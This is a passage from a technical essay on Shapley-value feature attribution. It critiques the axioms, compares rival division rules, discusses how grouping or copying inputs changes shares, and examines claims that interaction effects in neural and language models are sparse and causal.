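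This is enough to find B's attribution in the example without adding attributions across games. B's marginal contributions depend only on the dividends of AB and ABC, so B must receive what it would in the game 6u_AB + 3u_ABC. In that game, C has the same marginal contributions as in 3u_ABC, where all three inputs are interchangeable and receive 1 each, so C receives 1. A and B are also interchangeable, so they split the remaining 8 of the 9 units equally, and B receives 4.

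Equal division among the non-null inputs fails Young's condition. If the effect of C alone rose from 1 to 4, the output would rise from 12 to 15 and B's attribution from 4 to 5, although none of B's marginal contributions had changed. Khmelnitskaya proved, without assuming symmetry, that a rule must be additive if it is efficient, gives null inputs nothing, bases each input's attribution only on that input's own marginal contributions, and is either continuous or monotonic. Anyone who rejects additivity must therefore also reject at least one of these conditions.

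Kumar and colleagues also doubt that a division is what people want from an explanation, and the replies about additivity do not address this doubt. They give the example of a score equal to 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A person with x = 1 scores 2, while the average score is 0, so x receives an attribution of +2. She might conclude that raising x would raise her score, but 2 is already the maximum. With only one input, efficiency alone determines the attribution, so the example counts against using any efficient rule as a guide to action.

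Kumar and colleagues also argue from research into how people explain things to each other. People usually ask why one outcome occurred rather than a particular alternative, and they choose the contrasts that interest them. The Shapley value instead averages contrasts against every coalition. In one example from this research, a beetle grows long wings at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. When a beetle has both, people prefer to cite the temperature, because it is necessary and neither mutation is. The example has the same structure as the glove market, so the Shapley value gives 2/3 to the temperature and 1/6 to each mutation. This matches the order people prefer, but it still gives credit to the two mutations, which a selective explanation would omit.

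Kumar and colleagues also cite research in which many data scientists misunderstood the output of the SHAP software yet relied on it to judge whether a model was ready for deployment. The axioms cannot prevent this, because they constrain how a number is divided, not what a reader infers from the result. The critique is therefore stronger against the inference that Shapley values are useful because they uniquely satisfy the axioms than against additivity itself.

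### The axioms take the value function as given

Il Idrissi and colleagues separate the choice of v from the choice of how to summarise its 2ⁿ numbers in n attributions. The axioms constrain only the summary, so satisfying them does not make up for a badly chosen v. The Shapley value satisfies all four axioms for any table of outputs, including one produced with absurd replacement values. The null player axiom guarantees zero attribution only for inputs that never change v, and these are not always the inputs that the model does not use.

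The main example concerns the variance of a model's output rather than a single prediction. The model is f = X₁ + X₂, and there are three inputs, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The model does not use X₃, but X₃ has correlation ρ with X₁. The value v(S) is the fraction of the output's variance that can be predicted from the inputs in S. X₁ and X₂ each predict 1/2. X₃ alone predicts ρ²/2, because it carries information about X₁, but it adds nothing once X₁ is known. The dividend of X₁ and X₃ is therefore −ρ²/2, which corrects for counting the same information twice.

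The Shapley value divides this correction equally, which leaves X₃ with ρ²/2 − ρ²/4 = ρ²/4 and X₁ with 1/2 − ρ²/4. With a correlation of 0.9, X₃ receives about 20% of the variance even though the model never uses it. Il Idrissi and colleagues compare this with proportional marginal effects, which Herin and colleagues introduced in 2024. This rule divides the total proportionally, based on how much v falls when inputs are removed from the full set. Removing X₃ does not lower v, so X₃ receives 0 and the other two inputs receive 1/2 each.

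The example shows that the division rule can affect the attribution, which is in tension with the claim that it cannot correct a poor v. Both rules use the same information about predictable variance, but only one credits X₃. In terms of dividends, assigning the whole correction to X₃ instead of half gives the alternative result. Whether X₃ should receive zero depends on the question. An analyst has a reason to credit X₃ when asking which inputs carry information about the output, but not when asking which inputs the model uses. For the second question, the analyst could also keep the Shapley value and choose a v that varies X₃ while holding the other inputs fixed, which would make X₃ a null player.

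Il Idrissi and colleagues conclude that efficiency is the one axiom an attribution must satisfy, because it ties the attributions to the quantity under study. Efficiency alone would permit giving all 12 units in the three-input model to C, so an analyst still needs other grounds for choosing a rule. These researchers suggest designing the shares to suit each study's purpose, and find it unclear how to interpret the Shapley value's equal shares of the dividends meaningfully. Sarpong and Commey similarly hold that when two methods disagree, asking which is correct usually means asking which axioms one prefers. They cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

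### Models with several outputs

*Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction* (Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the four axioms apply to a model's whole list of outputs, the attributions for each output can depend only on that output and must be its ordinary Shapley values. Suppose a network predicts a patient's age and metabolic risk from the same blood measurements. An analyst might want the attributions for age to take account of how the measurements affect the risk score, since the two are related, but the axioms forbid this.

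The unanimity proof extends to this case almost unchanged. A dividend is now a list of numbers, one for each output. The null player axiom still gives outsiders zero for every output, and efficiency and symmetry still give each member an equal share of each number in the list, so no credit can move from one output to another. Biccari and colleagues present the result as conditional on the axioms. A method can combine outputs, they say, but only if it relaxes at least one axiom, for instance by requiring efficiency only for a weighted total of the outputs.

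Additivity also has the benefit of limiting how much Shapley values change when v changes slightly. If the value v assigns to any set of inputs differs by at most ε between two models, each Shapley value differs by at most 2ε. Equal division among the non-null inputs has no such guarantee, because an input's share jumps from nothing to a full share as soon as it has any effect.

### A rival rule with its own axioms

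Other rules have uniqueness theorems too. One is the rule that Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues (2026) propose in *ESENSC*, which uses only the outputs for the empty coalition, each input alone, the full set, and the full set with each input removed in turn. For n inputs, this requires at most 2n + 2 outputs instead of 2ⁿ, or 42 for 20 inputs. Each input first receives the average of what it adds alone and what the output loses when it is removed. The rule then divides any surplus or shortfall equally among the inputs for which at least one of these amounts is nonzero.

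In the three-input model, the averages are 6.5, 4.5 and 2.5, which add up to 13.5. Subtracting 0.5 from each gives 6, 4 and 2, the same as the Shapley value. The two rules always agree if no dividend involves more than two inputs.

Hiraki and colleagues prove that, with four or more inputs, ESENSC is the only rule that satisfies a set of five axioms. The Shapley value satisfies four of them: efficiency, null player, an equal split of pair effects in models without larger effects, and a condition on when the difference between two inputs' attributions must stay the same. It violates the fifth, information parsimony, which allows at most 2n + 2 coalition outputs to affect the result for n inputs. This axiom is a limit on computation rather than a principle of fairness.

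Hiraki and colleagues tested the rule on neural networks and tree-based models trained on housing and credit data. ESENSC stayed close to the exact Shapley values, which they could compute for up to 16 inputs, and was often closer than standard approximations. This agreement depends on the models and would fail where the combined effects of three or more inputs were large and unevenly spread.

They also give a four-input example in which the rules disagree about the sign of an attribution. Input 1 never lowers the output, because it adds 0.1 to every coalition except the other three inputs together, to which it adds nothing. The Shapley value gives it 0.075, while ESENSC gives it −0.05. ESENSC can also give zero to an input that matters only in coalitions of intermediate size. If the only non-zero dividends are 6 for AB and −6 for ABC, the Shapley values of A, B and C are 1, 1 and −2, but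 ESENSC gives all three zero. Both rules have uniqueness theorems, so the choice between them depends on whether the reduced computation justifies errors like these.

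## Whether an equal share of a joint effect is fair

Once additivity has separated the joint effects, the argument for dividing each one equally is that it depends equally on every input involved. In the three-input model, A and B together produce 6 units, and masking either one removes all 6. Neither input produces any of these units without the other, so no smaller part of the 6 could count as A's own. Zheng and colleagues similarly argue that the four words in "raining cats and dogs" play the same role in the combination, so each should receive a quarter of its effect.

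A and B are interchangeable in the game 6u_AB, so nothing in the game justifies an unequal split. They may still matter unequally in the computation that produces the 6 units.

A and B do differ in the rest of v, because A adds 2 units alone and B adds nothing. An analyst might conclude that A supplies the content and B only amplifies it, so A deserves more of the 6 units. Splitting them in proportion to what each input adds alone would give A all 6. This rule violates additivity, because the shares of one effect then depend on the sizes of other effects.

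### Redundant inputs of different strength

The same reasoning covers redundancy. If either A or B is enough to produce 6 units, the two are again interchangeable and receive 3 each. Masking one of them now removes nothing instead of everything, so the same pair of attributions can describe opposite situations. The results look stranger when the redundant inputs differ in strength. Chang, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games*, give an example with eight inputs, each equal to 1 when present and 0 when absent:

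f = max(x₁, x₂, x₃, 4x₄) + max(6x₅, 6x₆, 6x₇, 7x₈).

With every input present, the first maximum is 4, the second is 7 and the output is 11. Input 8 alone raises the output by 7, while input 4 alone raises it by 4. Yet input 8 has a Shapley value of 2.5, and input 4 has a Shapley value of 3.25.

The equal split of OR effects explains these numbers. Any one of inputs 5 to 8 can produce 6 units, and input 8 adds 1 more, so it receives 6/4 + 1 = 2.5. In the first maximum, any one of the four inputs can produce 1 unit, and input 4 adds 3 more, so it receives 1/4 + 3 = 3.25. Input 8 receives less than input 4 because three other inputs can each produce 6 of its 7 units.

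Chang and colleagues explain the result through interactions between pairs. For two inputs i and j and a coalition T that contains neither, the interaction is

v(T with i and j) − v(T with i) − v(T with j) + v(T).

The joint effect of i and j is how much the presence of j changes the marginal contribution of i. For A and B, it is 6 without C and 9 with C. For inputs 5 and 8, with everything else masked, it is 7 − 6 − 7 + 0 = −6.

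An input's Shapley value is what it adds alone plus a weighted sum of its interactions with every coalition T of the other inputs. With n inputs, the weight is 1/n divided by (n − 1 choose |T|). For A, this gives 2 + (6 + 0)/3 + (9 + 3)/6 = 6. Input 8 adds 7 units alone, but negative interactions reduce its Shapley value by 4.5, to 2.5.

### Convex games

A game is convex if, for any two coalitions S and T, v(S) + v(T) is at most v(S ∪ T) + v(S ∩ T). In a convex game, an input's marginal contribution never falls as the coalition it joins grows. Chang and colleagues prove that a game is convex exactly when none of its interactions is negative. If the game is convex, applying the definition with S as some coalition R plus i, and T as R plus j, shows that the interaction of i and j is at least zero. To prove that a game with no negative interactions is convex, they build the union one input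 at a time and add the interactions along the way.

The three-input model is convex because none of its interactions (0, 3, 6 and 9) is negative. Convexity is a weaker condition than having no negative dividends for combinations. For example, if each pair among three inputs had a dividend of 1 and the trio had a dividend of −1, every interaction would be 1 or 0, so the game would still be convex.

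Convexity matters to players because it guarantees that the Shapley value lies in the core, the set of divisions that distribute the whole output and give every coalition at least what it could produce on its own. A and B can produce 8 units without C, and they receive 10. In the model with two maxima, no division lies in the core, because the eight inputs add 1, 1, 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 7 alone, a total of 32, and there are only 11 units to distribute.

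Chang and colleagues conclude that efficiency is unjustified in such games because rational players would not all join the full coalition. This is a weak reason to reject it for model inputs, which do not choose whether to join. Efficiency alone does not cause input 8's low attribution, either. If input 8 always came first, it would receive all 7 units and inputs 5 to 7 would receive nothing. That division is in the Harsanyi set and is just as efficient. Input 8 receives only 2.5 units because the Shapley value also divides the 6 redundant units equally.

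### Keeping only the positive interactions

Chang and colleagues propose an alternative, Aggregated Positive Interactions, which uses the same formula but replaces every negative interaction with zero. In a convex game it equals the Shapley value. In the model with two maxima, no interaction is positive, so each input receives what it adds alone. Input 8 receives 7 and input 4 receives 4, which restores the order they expected.

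The attributions now add up to 32, although the output is 11. Inputs 5, 6 and 7 receive 6 each, even though masking all three leaves the output at 11. The rule now estimates what each input could contribute alongside a favourable set of other inputs, instead of dividing the output among them. This is closer to how Chang and colleagues describe the rule.

Saturation has the same consequence as redundancy. Their second example is 10σ(7x₁ + 6x₂) + 10σ(2x₃ + 0.1x₄), where σ is the sigmoid function, which levels off at 1 for large inputs. Input 1 alone adds 4.99, but its Shapley value is 2.51 because input 2 can push the sigmoid almost as far. Input 3 has a larger Shapley value, 3.73. With the negative interactions removed, inputs 1 and 3 receive 4.99 and 3.81. The four attributions then add up to about 14.0, while the output changes by only 8.9.

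Another drawback of Aggregated Positive Interactions is that its result depends on the sign of the output. Suppose a bank's model reports the score −f for rejecting a loan instead of f for approving it. Every interaction changes sign, so the game becomes convex and Aggregated Positive Interactions equals the Shapley value. Inputs 8 and 4 then receive −2.5 and −3.25, and input 4 again appears more important. Shapley values only change sign when the score does. Chang and colleagues warn that removing every negative interaction could misrepresent a model in tasks such as regression, where a decrease in the output is itself meaningful.

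They tested the rule on image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They divided each image into 400 patches and restored the patches one by one, starting with the highest attribution, until the classifier's output probabilities almost matched those for the full image. This took an average of 203 patches with Aggregated Positive Interactions, 282 with their estimate of the Shapley value, and 343 with Integrated Gradients. With KernelSHAP, a widely used estimator of Shapley values, it took 272. In another test, they measured the classifier's score after restoring the top 30% of patches or removing the bottom 30%, and KernelSHAP sometimes did better.

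They also applied the rule to BERT, a language model they used to classify film reviews as positive or negative. In one negative review, the top fifth of tokens by Shapley value included only "hardly be" from the phrase "can hardly be taken seriously on any level", while the new rule highlighted all of it. The whole phrase is a more readable explanation, but a couple of selected reviews cannot show how often the rule improves on the Shapley value.

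The patch counts are better evidence, but they test only whether a rule ranks useful patches first, not whether the amounts are right. A rule can rank inputs well without dividing anything. The best ranking also depends on the task. In the model with two maxima, input 8 is the best choice if only one input can be revealed, because it adds 7 on its own. But if the task is to find the input whose masking lowers the full model's output most, the answer is input 4, which lowers it by 3, compared with 1 for input 8. The Shapley value averages an input's effect over both cases, where it is added first or last, and every position in between.

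### Copies of the same input

Redundant inputs are sometimes exact copies. Ackölf and Sparks (2026), in *Organizational Learning in Materials Discovery Campaigns*, used the Shapley value to find which databases help researchers rank seven families of semiconductors by band gap. The databases were the players, and v(S) was how closely a ranking based only on the databases in S matched the measured order.

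Two of the databases ranked the families identically. Either one alone gave the same result as both, so their joint dividend was −0.107, which exactly cancelled the contribution of one of them. An equal split between the two is hard to dispute, but their combined credit is easier to dispute. In 59 of the 63 pools that held the first and at least one other database, adding the second improved the result, because the method gave each database one vote and their shared ranking now had two. When Ackölf and Sparks allowed only one vote per distinct ranking, the Shapley value of each of the two databases fell from 0.051 to 0.032.

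Copying an input can change the credit for its information even when the copy has no effect on the output. Suppose that A and B produce 6 units only in combination, so each receives 3. If a copy of A is added, the game has the structure of Shapley's glove market. B then receives 4, and A and its copy receive 1 each, so the credit for the information in A falls from 3 to 2. If either A or B alone were enough to produce the 6 units, adding a copy of A would give all three inputs 2 each, and the credit for the information in A would rise from 3 to 4. The division treats the inputs equally, but the credit for a piece of information depends on how many inputs carry it.

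### Grouping inputs

The analyst also decides what counts as a single input, and this choice can change the shares even when the model and the sentence stay the same. A language model may process "raining" as two tokens, "rain" and "-ing". If the inputs are words, "raining" receives a quarter of the joint effect of "raining cats and dogs". If the inputs are tokens, the phrase has five inputs, and the two parts of "raining" together receive two-fifths.

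Merging A and B into one player does the same in the three-input model. The merged player produces 8 units alone and adds 11 when C is already present, so its Shapley value is 9.5. C produces 1 alone and adds 4 to the merged player, so its value is 2.5. When A and B were separate players, they received 10 between them and C received 2. The values changed because the three-way effect is now split between two recipients instead of three, as in the Shapley interaction index.

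Suppose an effect has t members, k of which belong to the merged group. Those k members receive k/t of the effect as separate inputs and 1/(t − k + 1) of it as one player. The two fractions are equal if the effect involves only one member of the group or no inputs outside it. For any other positive effect, merging reduces the group's share.

Grouping inputs can even reverse the ranking of inputs 4 and 8 in the example from Chang and colleagues. If inputs 5, 6 and 7 become one player, the 6 redundant units are split between two players instead of four, and input 8 receives 3 + 1 = 4. Merging inputs 1, 2 and 3 raises input 4 only to 3.5. The low attribution of input 8 therefore depended on the analyst counting three interchangeable inputs separately.

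Zheng and colleagues take this conflict between partitions as their starting point, and propose a separate measure for a group of inputs. Their coalition attribution of S adds up the effects that contain every member of S, and gives S a share of each in proportion to its size:

Σ (|S| / |T|) I(T),

where the sum runs over every coalition T that contains all of S. (With OR effects, I(T) is the sum of the AND and OR effects of T.) For A and B, this gives 6 + (2/3) × 3 = 8. The Shapley values of A and B add up to 10, and Zheng and colleagues call the remaining 2 units the conflict term. It consists of the members' shares of effects that involve some of the group but not all of it, which here means the 2 units that A adds alone.

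| Quantity for A and B | Units |
|---|---|
| Sum of their separate Shapley values | 10 |
| Shapley value of A and B merged into one player | 9.5 |
| Coalition attribution of Zheng and colleagues | 8 |
| Their conflict term | 2 |

The coalition attribution equals v(AB) here only by coincidence, and it is not the value of the merged player. Zheng and colleagues introduce the conflict as a difference between partitions, which in this example is the gap between 10 and 9.5, but their conflict term does not measure that difference. If the three-way effect were the only effect in the model, the term would be zero, even though merging A and B would reduce their credit from 2 to 1.5. If the only effect were the 2 units from A alone, the term would be 2, even though merging would change nothing.

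The coalition attribution also doesn't measure a group's share of the output in the usual sense. For A, B and C together it is only 3, although the three inputs produce all 12 units, and adding a null player to any group reduces that group's attribution to zero. The measure is more useful for telling whether the model treats a set of inputs as a unit.

Zheng and colleagues use it for this purpose in a score from 0 to 1, which compares the absolute effects that contain the whole group with all the absolute effects that involve any of its members, each weighted by the group's share. For A and B, the score is 8/10. They first trained networks to reproduce 20 functions with known combinations of inputs. The average score was 0.948 for groups that the functions never split, 0.013 for groups that appeared only in part, and 0.590 for mixed cases.

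They then tested language models, including BERT and LLaMA, on sentences from film reviews, using ten words from each sentence as inputs. The phrase "mesmerizing performances" scored 0.743 in BERT and 0.746 in LLaMA. "Rivaling blair", which cuts the film title "Blair Witch" in half, scored 0.425 in BERT. On two sets of small images, groups of regions that formed a recognisable part, such as a horse's head, scored higher than random groups.

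Zheng and colleagues studied the network that estimates White's advantage in KataGo, an open-source Go program. Professional players chose ten stones as the inputs, and the other stones on the board stayed fixed. The coalition attributions indicated which groups of stones favoured White and which favoured Black. Five expert players compared these attributions with their own judgement and disagreed with some of them. The researchers suggest that the network may have learned long-term patterns that people miss, and report that the experts learned something from the results.

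The test with known functions is the most informative because we can check its results against correct answers. In the language and image tests, success meant agreement with human groupings. In Go, the researchers treated disagreement as a possible discovery, so the Go results illustrate a use of the measure but don't test it.

### Whether a joint effect has parts

An older argument in biology and philosophy is about whether a joint effect has parts to divide, rather than how to divide it. The geneticist Lewontin illustrates the problem in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, first published in 1974) with two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, the number each man lays is a fair measure of his contribution. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be absurd. Lewontin thought it equally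 absurd to say how much of a plant's height comes from fertiliser and how much from water, or how many inches of a man's height come from his genes. He argued that assigning amounts to causes is "conceptually impossible" when they interact.

In the three-input model, the 2 units from A alone and the 1 unit from C alone correspond to the bricks that each man laid, and the 6 units that A and B produce only together correspond to the wall that needs both mortar and bricks. Lewontin's argument therefore counts against dividing the 6 units into 3 and 3, but not against the total. An analyst who accepts the argument can report the dividends undivided, although for a model with many inputs the list of dividends could be far longer than a list of attributions.

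Lewontin also criticised the usual way around the problem, which is to divide the variation in a population instead of one individual's height. He pointed out that the components of variance add up by definition, and that their sizes depend on which genotypes and environments are common. People also misread the components as predictions of the effect of removing a source of variation, but removing one can increase the total variation, for example by leaving only the genotype that responds most strongly to its environment. Shapley values can be misread in a similar way, since the attribution to A is 6 but masking A lowers the output by 11.

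*Apportioning causal responsibility*, an essay from 1988 (Sober, 2010), starts with a particle accelerated by both gravity and electricity. Classical physics can determine which contributes more, because Newton's law gives the gravitational force that a mass produces and Coulomb's law gives the electrical force that a charge produces. Each force can be calculated without knowing the other, and both are in the same units. No output in v gives separate contributions for the 6 units that A and B produce jointly, since each input contributes to them only in combination with the other. Evidence that A and B had separate parts in the effect would have to come from how the model computes its output.

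Philosophers still debate whether causal contribution comes in degrees. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) take up this question in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute* and apply it to their own joint work.

Defenders of the equal split can avoid settling this debate by treating the split as a convention, which may be useful even if it does not measure a fact. There is a precedent in law, where a court may have to divide liability between people who caused a harm together. In *Causal Comparisons*, Strassfeld examines several meanings of the claim that one cause was more important than another and asks whether such comparisons could help apportion legal responsibility. A court can justify a rule by its consequences for the parties, such as treating like cases alike and compensating the victim in full.

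The equal split has some of the same virtues. It distributes the whole effect, favours no input and applies to every prediction in the same way. But inputs don't pay damages or collect rewards, so its justification has to come from how people use the attributions. The split can be useful to someone who wants a consistent summary that adds up to the output, but someone deciding which input to change would learn more from the undivided effects.

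Analysts would also have to agree on the inputs before calculating anything for the summary to be consistent. Otherwise, a lender who wanted income and savings to look less important could merge them into one input and reduce their combined share of any positive effect they have jointly with a third input.

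## In what sense the divided effects are causal

The dividends that the Shapley value splits are differences between a model's outputs. Zhang's group calls them causal effects because they can serve as the weights of a causal graph.

### A graph of switches, patterns and effects

Ren and colleagues build a separate graph for each input they want to explain, such as one sentence. It has three layers:

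- At the bottom is a switch Xᵢ for every input variable, equal to 1 if the variable is present and 0 if the analyst masks it.
- In the middle is a node C_S for every coalition S, which they call a causal pattern. It is the product of the switches in S, so it equals 1 only when every member of S is present.
- At the top is the output, Y = Σ w_S C_S, which adds up the effects of the triggered patterns.

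The weight w_S is the dividend I(S). For the three-input model, the graph amounts to the equation

Y = 2X_A + X_C + 6X_A X_B + 3X_A X_B X_C.

With A and B present and C masked, this gives 2 + 6 = 8, which is v(AB).

In one published example, the words "take", "it" and "easy" in "sit down and take it easy" form a pattern that means "calm down" and adds 2.0 to the network's output. A different sentence has a different graph of such patterns. In images, the pixels that show a cat's head in one picture may have a large joint effect, while pixels in the same positions in a picture of a bus have almost none.

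Equations like these form a structural causal model, a framework associated with Judea Pearl. Each variable is a function of its direct causes, and the result of an intervention is predicted by setting a variable and recalculating everything that depends on it. Ren and colleagues prove that, with the dividends as weights, the graph's output equals the network's output on all 2ⁿ masked versions of the input. This result is the Möbius inversion in causal terms, since a coalition S triggers exactly the patterns contained in S. The equality holds whether or not the inputs are correlated.

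The causal claim covers only the "mathematical causality between the input and the output of the DNN" (a deep neural network), not the "natural true causality" that the data may contain. Suppose a loan model has a positive joint effect for income and savings. The graph predicts what the model would return if the analyst masked the savings, but not what would happen to an applicant who lost them.

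### Masking as a factorial experiment

Within that limit, there is a good case for calling the effects causal. In a factorial experiment, a researcher tries every combination of several factors, such as growing plants with and without fertiliser and with and without extra water. The joint effect of fertiliser and extra water is the yield with both, minus the yield with each alone, plus the yield with neither. The dividend of A and B is the same calculation applied to the outputs of four runs of a model: 8 − 2 − 0 + 0 = 6.

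Masking lets the analyst intervene with more control than most field trials allow. The analyst sets each input directly, so no hidden factor can influence both the input's presence and the output. A trained network with fixed settings also returns the same output for the same input, so the analyst need not repeat runs to average out random error.

The dividends are still not the effects that researchers usually report from such an experiment. A dividend is measured with all the inputs outside the coalition masked, while a factorial effect averages over every setting of the other factors:

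| Contrast | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend | 2 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Factorial effect | 5.75 | 3.75 | 1.75 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

Textbooks often divide the interactions by another constant. The factorial effect of a single input is its Banzhaf value. Both rows come from the same eight runs and are causal in the same sense.

It is harder to establish whether the patterns themselves are causes. In a structural causal model, an analyst can intervene on any variable, including those in the middle layer. If the analyst switched off the pattern AB while leaving all three inputs present, the graph would predict an output of 12 − 6 = 6. No masked input corresponds to this intervention, because masking A or B also switches off other patterns. We therefore can't use the theorem to determine whether the prediction is right, or even what it would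 mean in an ordinary network. HarsanyiNet is an exception because each of its patterns has its own neurons, which an analyst could disable.

For other networks, the experiments support the narrower claim that the presence of A and B causes changes in the output, and that I(AB) measures how much their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects.

### Exact reproduction and internal mechanism

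The dividends of any function, even a table of random numbers, reproduce it exactly. Exact reproduction therefore does not guarantee that the graph encodes the same logic as the network, although Ren and colleagues say it does. Two networks that both returned the outputs of the three-input model would have identical graphs, even if one multiplied its inputs and the other looked up the answer in a list of eight entries.

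The same problem affects one of their experiments. They used the effects from several explanation methods to predict a network's output on every masked input, then calculated the mean squared error. The error was below 10⁻⁸ for the dividends and between about 51 and 11,000 for Shapley values, depending on the network and data set. But there are 2ⁿ dividends and only n Shapley values, so the dividends would give an error near zero even for an untrained network.

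A second experiment used functions with known patterns, such as x₁x₃ + x₃x₄x₅ + x₄x₆, where every variable is 0 or 1. The largest dividends matched the known patterns perfectly. They had to, because a product of such variables is 1 only when all of them are 1, so the formula is already a list of dividends. Ren and colleagues also trained two networks to imitate functions built from AND and OR. The overlap between the extracted and the known patterns was 0.97 and 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. Any network that learned to return the right outputs would score as well, however it computed them.

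Researchers also choose which kinds of pattern to use. As the (1 OR 1) example showed, AND effects, OR effects and mixtures of the two can all reproduce the same outputs. Allowing both kinds gives 2ⁿ⁺¹ candidate effects, twice the number of outputs they have to match. In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) acknowledge that AND-OR effects are not the only possible representation. They describe their method as projecting whatever patterns a network has onto the space of such effects.

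Ren and colleagues simplify their graph further by giving each recurring group of inputs its own node. For example, if x₅ and x₆ appear together in many patterns, the pair becomes one node. An algorithm looks for the groups that make the whole description shortest. These nodes make the graph easier to read, but they need not correspond to any neuron or layer.

### Why the number of effects matters

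The effects reproduce any network's outputs exactly, so the case for treating them as something the network has learned depends on sparsity, meaning that a few effects are enough to approximate all the outputs. Most functions are not sparse, so a network could fail this test. In a table of random outputs, for example, nearly every dividend differs from zero, and the dividends of large coalitions tend to be the largest because they combine the most outputs.

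A function can have few non-zero effects under one definition of an effect and many under another. Suppose a model with ten inputs returns +1 when an odd number of them is present and −1 when the number is even. The dividend of every coalition of k inputs is then 2ᵏ or −2ᵏ, so none of the 1,024 dividends is zero. In the factorial analysis, the same model has only one non-zero effect, the interaction of all ten inputs. Similarly, a model that adds 1 if any of ten inputs is present has 1,023 non-zero AND effects but only one OR effect.

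Finding a few large AND-OR effects therefore shows that the model's output response to masking can be described briefly in terms of such effects. It is weaker evidence about the internal computation, since two networks can compute the same outputs in different ways.

### Conditions that produce sparsity

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, give sufficient conditions for sparsity. Let ū(m) be the average of v(S) − v(no inputs) over all coalitions of m inputs. The conditions are:

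- No coalition larger than some size M has a non-zero dividend.
- The average ū(m) never falls as m grows, so the network becomes more confident, on average, as the analyst reveals more of the input.
- For any m′ no greater than m, ū(m′) is at least (m′/m)ᵖ ū(m), for some positive constant p. If p is 1, half of the inputs must on average produce at least half of the full rise in output.

These conditions limit the total dividend at each coalition size. Let A(k) be the sum of the dividends of all coalitions of k inputs. A random coalition of m inputs contains any given group of k with probability (m choose k) / (n choose k), so

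ū(m) = Σ [(m choose k) / (n choose k)] A(k).

In the three-input model, the totals are A(1) = 3, A(2) = 6 and A(3) = 3. The formula gives ū(2) = (2/3) × 3 + (1/3) × 6 = 4, the average of 8, 3 and 1. Ren, Gao and colleagues use the limits on the averages to derive that each total grows roughly as nᵖ, where n is the number of inputs, with a correction to the exponent. The number of possible coalitions of medium size grows much faster.

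Positive and negative effects can cancel, so the total can be small even when there are many effects. The proof therefore uses η(k), the ratio of the total A(k) to the sum of the absolute effects. If R effects of size k are each at least τ in magnitude, their absolute values add up to at least Rτ, so R is at most |A(k)| / (τ|η(k)|).

The conclusion therefore depends on limited cancellation, which the three conditions do not guarantee. If the dividend of AC rose by 100 and that of BC fell by 100, every average ū(m) would stay the same. Zhang, Ren and Lou replace the first and third conditions with a limit on how abruptly the average output can change. They measured the cancellation in trained networks and found that the uncancelled share averaged 0.376 for language models and 0.247 for image classifiers, and was above 0.1 for most inputs. These measurements support the assumption of limited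 cancellation only for the networks they tested.

Ren, Gao and colleagues checked their own conditions on 1,000 sentences with three language models, OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and Aquila-7B. They treated ten words of each sentence as inputs. The average output rose steadily with the number of words revealed for 85% to 90% of the sentences. The estimated values of p were mostly between 0.9 and 1.5. They set M to 9, which excludes only the coalition of all ten words, so the first condition was very weak in this test.

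Out of 1,024 candidate effects per sentence, the theoretical limit averaged 184 to 293, depending on the model. The models actually averaged 29 to 51, counting every effect larger than 5% of the strongest one. So the theorem rules out the densest outcomes, but most of the sparsity in these models is an empirical finding. Sentences that violated the second condition also had few effects, averaging 43 to 80.

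They list cases where sparsity fails, including random noise in the output, periodic functions, and tasks that depend on every input, such as deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones. They also list OR effects over many inputs, as when any one of a hundred blue patches is enough to identify the sky.

The proof relies only on the network's outputs, not its architecture. Ren, Gao and colleagues regard this as a strength, and conclude that sparsity comes from the task rather than the design of the network. But a network can therefore satisfy the proof's conditions without detecting word combinations internally. Any model whose confidence rises smoothly as the analyst reveals the input could satisfy them, provided that not too many effects cancel.

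### The measurements from 2023 to 2026

Ren and colleagues' 2023 figure of 10 to 100 patterns per input came from small networks that classified sentences by grammar or sentiment, recognised handwritten digits, or made predictions from tables such as census records. The examples they plotted had between 8 and 12 input variables. One hundred patterns would be 39% of the candidates with 8 variables and 2% with 12, so whether 100 is a small number depends on how many variables the input has.

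Since then, the laboratory has moved to larger models. Zhang, Ren and Lou studied image classifiers, language models with up to 14 billion parameters, and a network that recognises objects from points in three-dimensional space. In *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of language models, including versions of Qwen, LLaMA and Gemma, on 20 prompts from financial texts and 20 from Wikipedia articles. They report that a prompt usually yields 50 to 150 effects.

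| Networks tested | Inputs varied | Candidate effects | Effects that matter, per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small text, image and tabular networks (2023) | 8–12 | 256–4,096 | 10–100 |
| Three language models (2024) | 10 | 1,024 | 29–51 on average |
| Image, language and 3D-object networks (2026) | 9 or 10 | 1,024 or 2,048 | 10–79 on average |
| Pairs of language models (2026) | 10 | 2,048 | 50–150 |

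The counts are not strictly comparable, because the researchers used different thresholds. A single count can also mislead. For example, a 5% threshold would discard a thousand effects that are each 4% as large as the strongest, although together they could be 40 times as large as the strongest.

The better test is how well the remaining effects reproduce the outputs. Zhang, Ren and Lou kept the 100 largest effects for each input, added a constant, and accounted for 99.7% of the variation in the outputs across the masked inputs. If the 1,024 outputs were independent random numbers, the 100 largest factorial effects would account for only about 43% of their variation. So these networks respond to masking much more simply than an arbitrary function would, at least for the ten inputs the researchers varied.

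Agreement between networks is further evidence that the effects are not just products of the decomposition. Lou and colleagues count an effect as shared if it involves the same words and has the same sign in two models. Shared effects tended to be stronger and to involve fewer words than the others. Among the more advanced models, a score for how much of the output comes from shared effects ranged from 61% to 77%.

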